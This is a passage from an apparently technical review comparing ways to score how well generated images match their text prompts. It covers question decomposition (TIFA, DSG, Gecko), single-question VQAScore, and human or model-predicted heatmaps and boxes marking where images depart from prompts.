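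The low numbers for VQ2's questions are weak evidence about VQ2 as a whole. Cho and colleagues used VQ2's questions but not its method of scoring by the probability of "yes", and they found that PaLI often gave a valid answer that did not match the expected one.

TIFA's questions, answered by mPLUG, had a correlation of 0.60 with human ratings in Hu and colleagues' study and 0.35 in this one. The two studies used the same images but different raters. Hu and colleagues' instruction to count missing elements probably accounts for much of the drop. CLIPScore's correlation fell much less, from 0.33 to 0.28. One caption-based measure had a correlation of 0.38, higher than that of TIFA with mPLUG.

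DSG's advantage also depended on the kind of prompt. With PaLI, its correlation was 0.53 on ordinary photo captions, compared with 0.30 for TIFA. On DrawBench prompts, which test whether a model can combine several things correctly, TIFA was slightly ahead, at 0.59 compared with 0.56.

### A larger set of prompts

A set of 160 prompts cannot cover much of what people ask for. Cho and colleagues added 900 prompts from nine other collections to make DSG-1k, which has about eight questions per prompt. DSG-1k includes instructions for human poses, prompts from real users of image generators, and scenes that defy common sense, such as a man riding a jet ski through the desert.

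Wiles and colleagues objected that this set covers some skills much better than others and leaves out prompts longer than 200 characters. They built a larger set, Gecko2K, from two halves of 1,000 prompts each.

The first half, Gecko(R), is a new sample of prompts from the collections used to build DSG-1k. Wiles and colleagues gave more weight to rare skills, such as rendering text, and removed the limit on prompt length. As a result, 175 of the prompts are longer than 200 characters, and the longest has 570.

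The second half, Gecko(S), covers 12 skills divided into 36 narrower ones. A language model wrote most of the prompts, which people then checked. The narrower skills allow the difficulty to rise in steps. A counting prompt may specify two cats, one cat and two dogs, or fewer dogs than cats. Some prompts use ideas from psychology experiments, such as the word "blue" in green letters or a large H made of small S's.

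Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Muse and Imagen generated the images. The image ratings are the roughly 108,000 answers described in the first section, which come in four forms.

### Gecko's three changes

Wiles and colleagues also used the name Gecko for a question-based score of their own. It starts from TIFA and makes three changes.

The first change is meant to make the questions cover the whole prompt. A language model that writes all its questions at once may write several about one part of the prompt and none about another, especially if the prompt is long. Gecko therefore has the model first label the words that an image can show. "A red colored dog" becomes "A {1}[red colored] {2}[dog]", and the model then has to write a question for every label.

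In the worked examples for this step, each label also has a rating from 0 to 1 for how visible the thing is. "Gecko" gets 1.0 and "naive", as a style of drawing, gets 0.1. The distinction is sensible because a question about whether a picture is naive has no clear answer. But the final score doesn't use the ratings, so a question about "naive" would count as much as one about the gecko.

Labelling still leaves some doubt about how to divide a prompt. Some of the worked examples treat the word "a" as a count of one and others leave it unlabelled, so the number of questions can vary.

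The second change removes invented questions. Another language model estimates the probability that the prompt supports each question and its expected answer, a relation called entailment. Gecko drops the question if the probability is below 0.005. This threshold is so low that the filter should remove only clearly invented questions, whereas TIFA's word-matching filter can also reject good ones.

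Wiles and colleagues checked 1,800 questions by hand and found the filter right about 93% of the time. That figure may be less impressive than it sounds, because the filter removed only 13% of the questions that the language model PaLM-2 wrote. If a similar share of the checked questions were inventions, a filter that kept everything would have been right about 87% of the time.

The third change takes the VQA model's uncertainty into account. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 and "no" 0.40, with the rest spread over other words. TIFA would treat this as a plain "yes". Gecko divides the probability of the expected answer by the total for all the answer choices:

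Gecko score = (1/N) × Σ [p(expected answer to question i) / sum of p over the answer choices for question i]

Here the question contributes 0.45/0.85, or 0.53, instead of 1.

Wiles and colleagues describe the formula's terms as negative log likelihoods, which are large for unlikely answers and close to zero for likely ones. Images that match their prompts would then score low. If "yes" is the expected answer and has a probability of 0.9, against 0.1 for "no", the negative log likelihoods are 0.105 and 2.303, so a confident correct answer would contribute only 0.105/2.408, or 0.04. But in the published results for a prompt about a bridge with no cars on it, Gecko gave all four images more than 0.9, and the raters also thought that they matched. The description is almost certainly a slip, so the formula above uses probabilities.

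To see what each change contributed, Wiles and colleagues added them one at a time. The table shows Pearson correlations with two of the forms of human rating. (Pearson's correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line, so it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.)

| Version | Gecko(R), Likert | Gecko(R), word-level | Gecko(S), Likert | Gecko(S), word-level |
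|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| + word labels | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| + normalised probabilities | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| + entailment filter | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

With Likert ratings, the filter helped most and the word labels hardly helped at all. The labels helped more with the word-level ratings on Gecko(R), where they raised the correlation by 0.07. This makes sense because word-level raters mark every word of the prompt, and a score can't reflect their judgement of a word that no question covers. How much each change contributed may depend on the order in which Wiles and colleagues made the changes.

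How much the filter helps also depends on the language model that writes the questions. When Wiles and colleagues replaced PaLM-2 with the newer Gemini Flash, the filter removed only 2% of the questions, so it could do little to improve the set.

### Is the graph necessary?

Gecko has no dependency graph. Wiles and colleagues left it out to keep the method simple, and they still got higher correlations than DSG with the same language model and the same VQA model. These are Spearman correlations:

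| Prompts and form of rating | TIFA | DSG | Gecko |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA's 160 prompts, Likert | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Gecko(R), Likert | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Gecko(S), Likert | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Gecko(R), rater-answered questions | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gecko(S), rater-answered questions | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In the last two rows, raters answered questions generated with DSG's method. This should have favoured DSG, but it did no better than a tie on Gecko(S).

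A score can therefore track human ratings well without a graph. But the comparison doesn't show that the graph is useless, because Gecko also has a filter and normalised probabilities, which DSG lacks. Adding a graph to Gecko might improve it further.

Cho and colleagues tested the graph on its own by keeping DSG's questions the same and changing only how the score treated the dependencies. With PaLI as the VQA model, the results were:

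| Treatment of dependent questions | Correlation with Likert ratings | Answers that match people's |
|---|---|---|
| Count as "no" if the parent's answer is "no" | 0.571 | 73.8% |
| Drop out if the parent's answer is "no" | 0.561 | 71.4% |
| Graph ignored | 0.570 | 65.2% |

Removing DSG's graph barely changed the correlation, which stayed far above TIFA's 0.431, so the advantage came from the questions themselves. Results with the other two VQA models followed the same pattern.

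With the graph, 73.8% of the individual answers matched people's answers, compared with 65.2% without it. Cho and colleagues conclude that people take dependencies into account without being asked. However, they had asked the raters to mark a question as invalid if it was about something missing from the image, which weakens their evidence because some of the gain may come from this instruction. The graph is still useful because it prevents confusing answers, such as that there is no bicycle and then that the bicycle is red. This matters more to a person who reads the answers than to a developer who only wants a score.

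Neither method's structure guarantees that the expected answers are right. For the prompt "A bridge with no cars on it", DSG asked whether there were cars, and its code gives credit only for "yes". Raters thought the four images matched the prompt almost perfectly, but DSG gave each of them 0.25. Three of the four scored only 0.5 even when people answered DSG's questions, so the fault was in the questions, and a better VQA model would not have fixed it.

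DSG's all-or-nothing answers can also give two similar images the same score, as TIFA's probably did on Winoground. On Gecko(S), DSG's scores matched the raters' side-by-side choices 58.1% of the time, while Gecko's matched them 74.6% of the time. Gecko's normalised probabilities probably account for much of this difference, since they make exact ties rare.

### Longer prompts

Long prompts make all of these problems harder. One prompt in Gecko(R) describes a snowboarding scene in six sentences, including the tracks in the snow, a rock, a tree, the jacket's two colours and the board's colour. Most of these details depend on the snowboarder. Under DSG's rule, if a VQA model overlooked the snowboarder, the image would lose credit for most of its details, even if it showed them correctly.

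A longer list is also more likely to include a bad question. The filter's results suggest that 13% of PaLM-2's questions are invented. If invented questions occur independently, a list of eight has a 67% chance of containing at least one. At Gemini Flash's rate of 2%, the chance falls to 15%. The 2026 reward system described in the first section uses an average of 18 questions per prompt, and a list that long would have a 30% chance even at the 2% rate. One invented question among 18 changes the score very little, but it can mislead a person looking for the fault in an image, because it may be the only question answered "no".

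Human ratings are also less dependable for long prompts, which makes it harder to judge the quality of the questions. In Gecko(R), the prompts on which raters agreed most averaged 54 characters, and those on which they disagreed most averaged 173. The longer prompts also tended to mention named things or ask for written text, so length may not be the only reason for the disagreement. When Gemini Flash wrote and answered the questions, Gecko's Spearman correlation with Likert ratings on Gecko(R) rose from 0.55 to 0.58, slightly above the correlation for a single question about the whole prompt with the same model.

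Google now offers Gecko as a service. According to Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics*, the service makes two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash per image and returns a score, the questions and a verdict on each. The score is the image's "passing rate", which sounds more like TIFA's share of expected answers than Gecko's average of probabilities. If so, the correlations above may not apply to it. For most rubric-based metrics, Google Cloud lets developers generate the questions separately from answering them, so a person can check the list for duplicates, gaps and invented details before any image is scored.

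## Does one yes/no question about the whole prompt work as well?

VQAScore needs no list of questions, so nobody has to check one for gaps or invented details. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, put the whole prompt into a fixed template: "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." For the dogs, the question becomes:

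- Does this figure show "two brown dogs beside a red bicycle"? Please answer yes or no.

A VQA model receives the image and this question. Before it outputs a word, it gives every possible next word a probability. The single-question score is the probability of "yes":

VQAScore = P("yes" | image, question)

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.12 for the picture of two brown dogs on a lawn, and 0.45 for a second picture that matches the prompt except that the bicycle is orange. If the model's output were only "yes" or "no", it would be "no" for both, and the pictures would tie. Ranking them by probability puts the second picture first, as most people would.

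A rater can infer from the 0.12 that the picture probably doesn't match the prompt, and that it matches less well than the picture with the orange bicycle. The rater can't infer that the bicycle is missing, because a picture of one black dog beside a red bicycle might also score 0.12. The score also doesn't mean that the picture shows 12% of the prompt, since the question-based score of 3/6 indicates that it shows half.

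The single number is also hard to check. If a VQA model answers "no" to "Is there a bicycle?", a rater can check the answer within a second or two. To check a score of 0.12, the rater has to compare the whole picture with the whole prompt, which is the task the score was supposed to help with.

### The CLIP-FlanT5 model

VQAScore works with any VQA model that provides the probabilities of its answers. Lin and colleagues could not use GPT-4 Vision, the best-known model at the time, because OpenAI's interface did not provide these probabilities. They used two open models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, and trained a third, CLIP-FlanT5.

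LLaVA-1.5 processes the image first and the question second, and each part of the input can affect only what comes after it, so the question can't change how the model represents the image. CLIP-FlanT5 joins CLIP's image encoder to FlanT5, a language model that processes the image and the question together, so each can affect how the model represents the other. For example, a question that mentions a bicycle can change which details of the image the model picks up.

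The training had two stages. The first used 558,000 captioned images to connect the image encoder to the language model, and the second used 665,000 examples from public VQA datasets. The second stage was essential. It raised the share of items the model passed from 11.0% to 46.0% on Winoground, which tests whether a method can match two photographs with two similar captions.

A version with 3 billion parameters passed 34.8%, compared with 29.8% for a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with the same training data. Lin and colleagues credit both the two-way reading and FlanT5's earlier training on more than 400 language datasets, many with difficult questions, but the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

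The wording of the question matters more for some models than for others. Across 16 wordings, CLIP-FlanT5's result on Winoground ranged from 40.8% to 46.5%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 18.2% to 35.0%. The expected answer should be short. When Lin and colleagues measured the probability of "Yes it does" instead of "Yes", CLIP-FlanT5's result fell from 44.8% to 17.0%, probably because the score then also depended on how likely the model was to use that phrase.

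### Does splitting a sentence lose its meaning?

Lin and colleagues argue that a list of small questions can lose the way a sentence fits together. One of their examples is the Winoground caption "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily". DSG's questions for it include:

- Is the someone happy?
- Is there another person?
- Is there a phone?

If a photograph shows the person on the phone angry and the one sitting happy, all three answers could still be "yes", because there is a phone, a second person and someone happy. The single question contains the whole sentence, so a good enough VQA model should answer "no".

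A question can be ambiguous when a prompt has two things of the same kind. If the prompt describes a sleeping brown dog and a barking black one, "Is the dog brown?" could refer to either dog. The six questions about the dogs and the bicycle do not have this problem, because each thing in that prompt has its own name.

The fault could lie in how DSG writes questions instead of in decomposition itself. "Is the person on the phone happy?" is also a small question, and it does tell the two photographs apart. *DEPICT* tests this. With Qwen3.5-27B throughout, questions written from DSG's tuples passed 44.8% of Winoground's items, questions written directly from the whole caption passed 65.8%, and the single question passed 75.5%. Better question writing therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between DSG's questions and the single question.

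The single question also handles "no" and "without" more easily. For the prompt "A bridge with no cars on it", DSG gave credit only if there were cars, whereas VQAScore's question contains the "no". *DEPICT* tested this on NegBench, where a method has to pick the right caption for a photograph from four, many of which mention something absent. The single question picked the right caption 84.7% of the time, while questions that gave credit only for "yes" did so 19.1% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing.

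### Tests on the same VQA models

Lin and colleagues ran TIFA, VQ2 and DSG on the same three VQA models that they used for VQAScore. The table shows the share of Winoground items that each method passed.

| VQA model | TIFA | VQ2 | DSG | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 14.5% | 11.3% | 14.0% | 28.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 15.5% | 10.0% | 15.5% | 29.8% |
| CLIP-FlanT5 | 16.0% | 14.0% | 9.8% | 46.0% |

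VQAScore won by a wide margin with every model, and the results on EqBen, a test of the same form, were similar. VQ2's numbers deserve some caution because Lin and colleagues' version, as they describe it, used the probability of the expected answer to an open question, while Yarom and colleagues had turned each question and answer into a yes/no question. The original VQ2, with the VQA model PaLI, passed 30.5%.

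The comparison with TIFA and DSG changes two things at once, since VQAScore asks a single question and also uses a probability instead of a plain answer. Lin and colleagues separated these with CLIP-FlanT5:

| Questions | Plain answers | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| DSG's questions | 9.8% | 28.3% |
| One question about the whole caption | 15.3% | 46.0% |

Using probabilities instead of plain answers made a larger difference than replacing DSG's questions with a single question. Probabilities added 18.5 percentage points with DSG's questions and 30.7 with the single question. Switching to the single question added 5.5 points with plain answers and 17.7 with probabilities.

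Winoground exaggerates the value of using probabilities instead of plain yes/no answers, because it counts a tie as a failure. With plain answers to the single question, a model passes an item only if it answers "yes" for both true image-caption pairs and "no" for both false ones. Many VQA models answer "yes" too often. LLaVA-1.5, for example, answered "yes" to 80% of the DSG questions on Winoground whose correct answer was "no". If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the true caption and 0.7 for the false one, the plain answers tie, but the probabilities still rank the captions correctly. But a rater who saw only the 0.7 would think the false caption was probably true.

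On human judgements of generated images, the single question's lead was much smaller. These are ROC AUC values for the three test sets on which Yarom and colleagues compared TIFA and VQ2:

| Test set | DSG with LLaVA-1.5 | VQAScore with LLaVA-1.5 | VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrawBench | 78.8% | 82.2% | 85.3% |
| EditBench | 69.0% | 70.6% | 77.0% |
| COCO captions | 76.2% | 79.4% | 85.0% |

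The first two columns of results differ only in method, and the last two only in model. Switching from DSG to VQAScore's single question added 3.4 points on DrawBench and 1.6 on EditBench. Switching from LLaVA-1.5 to CLIP-FlanT5 added another 3.1 and 6.4 points, respectively. Comparing DSG using LLaVA-1.5 with VQAScore using CLIP-FlanT5 would therefore credit the single question with gains that came from the model.

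### GenAI-Bench

Lin and colleagues thought the prompts in these test sets were too simple to show what the single question could do, so they built GenAI-Bench. Two graphic designers who use image generators in their work wrote its 1,600 prompts with some help from ChatGPT. About half are "basic" and describe objects, attributes, scenes and relations. The rest also involve counting, comparison, negation, words like "every", or telling similar things apart, such as three flowers of different colours.

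Three people rated each image from 1 to 5, with high agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72). The follow-up paper, *GenAI-Bench* (2024), extended the ratings from 527 prompts to all 1,600. There, VQAScore had a Kendall correlation of 0.40 with the image ratings, compared with 0.22 for DSG on the same VQA model and 0.12 for CLIPScore.

The averages also show why a single score is hard to interpret without a comparison. On the basic prompts among the first 527, images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 had an average human rating of 3.1, close to the point on the scale labelled "several minor discrepancies", despite an average VQAScore of 0.78. DALL-E 3's images had an average rating of 4.3 and an average VQAScore of 0.90, so a difference of 0.12 in VQAScore corresponded to a difference of more than one point in human ratings.

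*GenAI-Bench* also tested whether the score could choose the best of several images. DALL-E 3 and SD-XL each generated nine images per prompt for 800 of the prompts, and three people rated every image. Each method then picked the image it scored highest, either from three of the images or from all nine. The table gives the average human rating of the images picked.

| Method of choosing | DALL-E 3, best of 3 | DALL-E 3, best of 9 | SD-XL, best of 3 | SD-XL, best of 9 |
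|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.03 | 4.03 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| CLIPScore | 4.05 | 4.01 | 3.34 | 3.37 |
| DSG | 4.09 | 4.12 | 3.34 | 3.39 |
| VQAScore | 4.16 | 4.25 | 3.43 | 3.56 |
| The human ratings themselves | 4.39 | 4.61 | 3.66 | 3.95 |

Choosing among nine images by VQAScore gave about 40% of the improvement that choosing by the human ratings gave. The real share is probably somewhat higher, because the last row uses the same ratings to choose the image and to judge the choice. Any image that raters happened to overrate is therefore more likely to be chosen.

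For DALL-E 3, VQAScore's advantage over DSG came entirely from the harder prompts. On basic prompts, the best of nine averaged 4.62 with VQAScore and 4.61 with DSG. On advanced prompts, it averaged 4.05 and 3.84. (For SD-XL, VQAScore was ahead on both.)

A probability works well for choosing among images. A score based on six yes/no questions can take only seven values, so at least two of nine images must tie. The probability doesn't explain the choice, but that doesn't matter because a program makes it.

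### Gecko and VQAScore on the same model

Gecko is a stronger example of decomposition than TIFA or DSG, which use plain answers. It filters its questions and uses the probabilities of the answers. In the fairest 2024 comparison of decomposition with a single question, Wiles and colleagues ran Gecko and VQAScore on the same model, Gemini Flash, which also wrote Gecko's questions.

| Prompts and measure | Gecko | VQAScore |
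|---|---|---|
| Gecko(R), Spearman correlation with Likert ratings | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Gecko(S), Spearman correlation with Likert ratings | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gecko(R), agreement with side-by-side choices | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| Gecko(S), agreement with side-by-side choices | 78.8% | 76.5% |

(The text of the paper gives the side-by-side results the other way round, with VQAScore ahead on Gecko(S) and Gecko ahead on Gecko(R).)

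Gecko led narrowly on three of the four. Replacing PaLM-2 and PaLI with Gemini Flash made more difference, raising Gecko's agreement with side-by-side choices on Gecko(R) from 62.1% to 72.2%. Gecko had a clearer lead on generated videos, where its Pearson correlation with Likert ratings was 0.45 and VQAScore's was 0.33.

Lin and colleagues found that their single question beat decomposition, while Wiles and colleagues found that their decomposed score, Gecko, slightly beat the single question. Each team may have tuned its own method more carefully than the other's. But the results are compatible, because the decomposition methods that Lin and colleagues tested lacked Gecko's filter and normalised probabilities.

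### Newer models

In *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators*, Chen, Ross and colleagues (2025) had five open models score TIFA's 800 images. Each model scored them both by writing, filtering and answering multiple-choice questions and by answering VQAScore's single question. The table shows the scores' Spearman correlations with the Likert ratings that Cho and colleagues had collected.

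| Model | Generated questions | Single question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.579 | 0.606 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.587 | 0.543 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 0.607 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.603 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.658 | 0.746 |

The single question did better than the generated questions with four of the five models, although the generated questions were ahead with Llama on Kendall's correlation. The single question's results varied more, from 0.543 to 0.746, so the choice of model matters more with it. Chen and colleagues chose it for their own evaluation system partly because it needs only one pass per image. But their generated questions used plain answers rather than probabilities, so this comparison also mixes the effect of decomposition with that of probabilities.

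*DEPICT*, from October 2026, separates them. It includes Soft-TIFA, which averages the probability of "yes" over a list of questions, and runs every method on Qwen3.5-27B. These are Spearman correlations with human ratings on GenAI-Bench, on TIFA's 800 images and on RichHF-18K, a set of images with detailed human feedback:

| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA's images | RichHF-18K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 |
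| Soft-TIFA | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 |

The single question did much better than Soft-TIFA on GenAI-Bench and slightly better on RichHF-18K, but slightly worse on TIFA's images. Using probabilities instead of plain answers explains little of the gap on GenAI-Bench. With the same questions, it raised the correlation only from 0.513 to 0.546, compared with 0.698 for the single question.

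The test sets may have favoured the methods of the people who made them. GenAI-Bench's designers wrote prompts whose meaning depends on sentence structure, the kind on which Lin and colleagues expected decomposition to fail. For TIFA's images, *DEPICT* used the original ratings from Hu and colleagues, whose raters had to count missing elements, much as a question-based score does. Chen and colleagues instead used Cho and colleagues' ratings of the same images, which may be one reason the single question did better in their study.

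A stronger model improves both approaches, but it doesn't always make up for a weaker method. *DEPICT* also ran DSG and VQAScore on the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. With this small model, VQAScore's single question scored 0.628 on GenAI-Bench, higher than DSG's 0.549 with the large model. On TIFA's images, it scored 0.658, slightly lower than DSG's 0.673 with the large model.

A newer model is not always better. Replacing CLIP-FlanT5 with Qwen3-VL-4B raised VQAScore's correlation from 0.553 to 0.628 on GenAI-Bench but lowered it from 0.695 to 0.658 on TIFA's images. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that CLIP-FlanT5 distinguished between image models less well than GPT-4o did, though the two showed similar trends.

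### Using both

*DEPICT*'s own score is the average of a single-question score and a question-based score. Unlike Soft-TIFA's questions, its questions can have "no" as the expected answer. On GenAI-Bench, the average correlated at 0.720 with human ratings, compared with 0.698 for the single question alone. The average also correlated more strongly on the other two sets, but by margins small enough to be due to chance.

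The single question and the list of questions make different mistakes. When *DEPICT* compared pairs of items from GenAI-Bench, the two scores disagreed about which item was better in 19% of cases. In those cases, the single question agreed with the human ratings 53% of the time, the list 47% and the average of the two scores 60%. But the benefit of averaging depends on the quality of the questions. Averaging the single-question score with Soft-TIFA's score instead brought no improvement on GenAI-Bench, and on NegBench it lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 62.2%.

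## How can an aid show where the image departs from the prompt?

If one of the two dogs is brown and the other black, the answer to "Are the dogs brown?" is "no", but the rater still has to find the black one unless the aid marks it. Several research groups have collected such marks from people and trained models to predict them. Marks work well for things that are visible but wrong, and poorly for missing things, because a missing bicycle has no obvious place in the picture.

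### Marking the image and the words

The first large collection of this kind is RichHF-18K, from Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*. It has about 18,000 images, most of them photorealistic, with prompts of 3 to 20 words. The images come from Pick-a-Pic, a web application whose users generated pictures with versions of Stable Diffusion and chose the ones they preferred. For each image, a trained rater works through three steps on one screen:

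1. Mark points where the image is implausible (an artefact, such as a hand with six fingers) and, in another colour, points where it doesn't match the prompt.
2. Click on the words of the prompt that the image leaves out or gets wrong.
3. Give four scores from 1 to 5, for plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

Each point stands for a disc with a radius of 1/20 of the image's height. In a square image, one disc covers about 0.8% of the area, so a rater needs several points to cover a whole dog. Liang and colleagues chose points over boxes because points are faster to place and can follow irregular shapes. The 27 raters spent about 3,000 hours in total. Three raters reviewed each image, averaging a little over three minutes each.

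The instructions for mismatches depend on what is wrong:

| What is wrong | Mark in the prompt | Mark in the image |
|---|---|---|
| A person, animal or object is missing | Its word | None |
| An attribute is wrong, such as a colour | The attribute | The object |
| An action is wrong | The action | The region of the wrong action |
| The number is wrong | The number | None |
| The position is wrong | The position | None |

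If the prompt asks for a red bicycle and the image shows a blue one, a rater clicks on "red" in the prompt and on the bicycle in the image. If the image has no bicycle, the rater clicks only on "bicycle" in the prompt.

### Combining three raters

A program averages the three raters' scores and keeps a word as misrepresented if at least two of them marked it. For the regions, it turns each rater's points into a map that is 1 inside the discs and 0 outside, then averages the three maps into a heatmap whose values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. For a blue bicycle, the three raters' discs would largely overlap, so most of the bicycle would have a value of 2/3 or 1.

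A missing bicycle is harder to mark on the image. Suppose one rater follows the instructions and marks nothing in the image, the second marks the grass to the left of the dogs, and the third marks the grass to the right. The heatmap then has two faint spots with a value of 1/3, both on grass that has nothing wrong with it. But if all three raters click on "bicycle" in the prompt, the word stays marked after the vote, and anyone who sees it knows what to look for.

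Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it is "somewhat ambiguous" how to label absent objects. The instructions tell raters to mark no region if an object is missing, a number is wrong or something is in the wrong place. Raters may not always have followed this rule, since 851 of the 995 test images have at least one marked region of mismatch, which is a lot if those faults went unmarked. Liang and colleagues also describe the other 144 images as having no mismatch. That doesn't follow, because under the instructions an image whose only fault is a missing bicycle should also have an empty heatmap.

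The paper reports how well raters agreed on scores, but not how well they agreed on locations. All three raters gave the same score about 25% of the time, and their scores were within one point of each other about 85% of the time.

### Predicting the marks

The prediction model takes an image and its prompt and produces all three kinds of feedback. It first divides the image into small patches and turns each patch, and each piece of the prompt, into a vector. An encoder then processes the vectors of the image and the prompt together, as CLIP-FlanT5 does. From there:

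- For the heatmaps, the model arranges the patch vectors in a grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the image, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel.
- For the scores, further layers reduce the same kind of grid to a single number.
- For the words, a text decoder writes the prompt out again and adds a tag to each word that the image misrepresents.

Liang and colleagues tried two versions. One has a separate output component for each of the seven outputs. The other has only three, one for each kind of output, and adds a phrase such as "implausibility heatmap" to the prompt to specify which output it should produce. The second version was much better at artefact heatmaps and about as good at the rest. These are its results on the test set:

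| Output | Measure | Best baseline | Prediction model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact heatmap | Correlation with raters' heatmap | 0.506 | 0.556 |
| Mismatch heatmap | Correlation with raters' heatmap | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| Plausibility score | Pearson correlation | 0.495 | 0.693 |
| Prompt-match score | Pearson correlation | 0.398 | 0.474 |
| Misrepresented words | F1 | – | 43.9% |

(The heatmap correlations compare two maps pixel by pixel and cover only images in which raters marked something.)

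Liang and colleagues compared their model's artefact heatmaps with those of ResNet-50, a standard image network that they trained on the same task. For mismatch heatmaps they used a much weaker baseline, which shows the pixels that most affect CLIP's similarity score. Its correlation with the raters' marks was 0.015, or almost none. Beating it is not much of an achievement, and their model's correlation of 0.212 is still low.

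The paper also reports a lower mean squared error for mismatch heatmaps (0.003) than for artefact heatmaps (0.009). This doesn't show that the mismatch predictions are better, because mismatch heatmaps are mostly blank and even a blank prediction would have a small error. For example, on a square image where two of the three raters marked the same single spot, a completely blank prediction would have an error of about 0.0035.

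Raters had marked 61.3% of the words the model tagged (precision), but the model tagged only 34.1% of the words raters marked (recall). For the prompt "Two cats watering roses in a greenhouse", raters marked "two", "watering" and "greenhouse", and the model missed only "watering". A tagged word is therefore a useful hint about where to look, but the lack of tags elsewhere is only weak evidence that the image matches the rest of the prompt.

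Some of the markings are doubtful. One prompt asked for a photograph of a fat orange cat with lasagna in its mouth, "shot on Leica M6". Both the raters and the model marked "Leica" and "M6" as misrepresented, although it is hard to see how a picture could show which camera took it.

### Do people agree on where a fault is?

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization* that the prediction model and its code were never released. Others have trained their own models on the public data. One of these, *ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), builds on a general multimodal model with 3 billion parameters. It draws boxes around likely faults and writes out its reasoning before producing scores and heatmaps.

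ImageDoctor was far better than the earlier model at judging how well an image matches its prompt, but hardly better at showing where it doesn't. Its prompt-match score had a correlation of 0.808 with the raters' score, compared with 0.474 for the earlier model. The correlation for its mismatch heatmap was 0.225, compared with 0.212. The boxes do seem to help, since the heatmap's correlation fell from 0.224 to 0.160 when Guo and colleagues trained a version without them.

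The component that draws the heatmaps may be too weak, since it is small and the artefact heatmaps improved just as little. The raters' marks may also be too inconsistent for any model to predict. The best evidence on this comes from SDG-30K, a newer dataset described in *Where, What, Why, and Importance* by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026). For this dataset, 112 annotators drew boxes around the faults in 30,096 images from four recent image models, and 16 other people then marked the test images again from scratch.

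Zhang and colleagues compare two boxes by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. Two boxes of the same size score 0.5 if one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. The table gives agreement between the new and original boxes as F1, where 1 would mean every box had a match.

| Overlap needed for a match | Artefacts | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 0.278 | 0.409 |
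| At least 0.1 | 0.462 | 0.563 |

People agreed better on whether an image had any mismatch (F1 of 0.712) than on where it was. Many boxes had no match even under the loose standard, which requires boxes to share only a tenth of their area.

People agreed more on mismatches than on artefacts, even though a mismatch is often harder to place. This is probably partly because the average mismatch box is almost ten times as large as the average artefact box, and large boxes overlap more easily. A large box also gives a rater less information. For example, if a bicycle is missing and two people each put a box around the whole lawn, their boxes agree perfectly but don't show where the bicycle should be.

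Zhang and colleagues trained a model to draw the boxes. At the stricter standard, it scored 0.263 for artefacts and 0.387 for mismatches. Without special training, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.200 and 0.307, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.035 and 0.292. The trained model is close to human performance, but only because people agree so little with each other.

Disagreement about where to mark a mismatch also makes predicted heatmaps faint. ImageDoctor's training penalises the squared error of its heatmaps, so the best prediction for an uncertain spot is the average value that raters would give it. Suppose one rater in three marks the missing bicycle, and is equally likely to choose any of ten places. The best prediction for each place is then 1/3 × 1/10, or about 0.03, which is too faint to notice on a heatmap.

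A test by Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. They used ImageDoctor's heatmaps to decide which images in RichHF-18K had a mismatch. With a threshold of 0.10, the heatmaps identified 14% of the images that did, and with a threshold of 0.33, only 0.4%. Zhang and colleagues' own model, which draws boxes instead, identified 50%, although it had no training on that dataset. (Both were right at least 95% of the time when they reported a mismatch.)

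### Adding a reason

In SDG-30K, each box comes with a type (artefact or mismatch), a written reason and an importance score. The dataset treats a missing object as a mismatch, so annotators have to put a box somewhere. One sample reason in the guidelines is "hat mentioned in prompt is absent". A missing hat has a natural place, on somebody's head, but for the missing bicycle an annotator could box the grass on either side of the dogs or the whole picture. The reason "red bicycle is absent" would be equally clear with any of these boxes or without one.

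Two experiments on repairing images also suggest that written reasons are useful. Zhang and colleagues gave the same image editor either boxes with written reasons or feedback based on ImageDoctor's heatmaps. In blind comparisons of 873 cases, people preferred the result from boxes and reasons in 11.0%, preferred the other in 3.9%, and saw no difference in the rest. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write editing instructions from several kinds of feedback, including RichHF-18K's marked words and heatmaps. They chose written critiques from a model called LLaVA-Critic because these led to edited images with higher scores, though other models, not people, assigned the scores. Both experiments tested feedback for programs that repair images, and a person judging an image may need something different.

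(The repairs that Liang and colleagues show, in which an image model redraws the marked regions, use the artefact heatmaps and not the mismatch heatmaps.)

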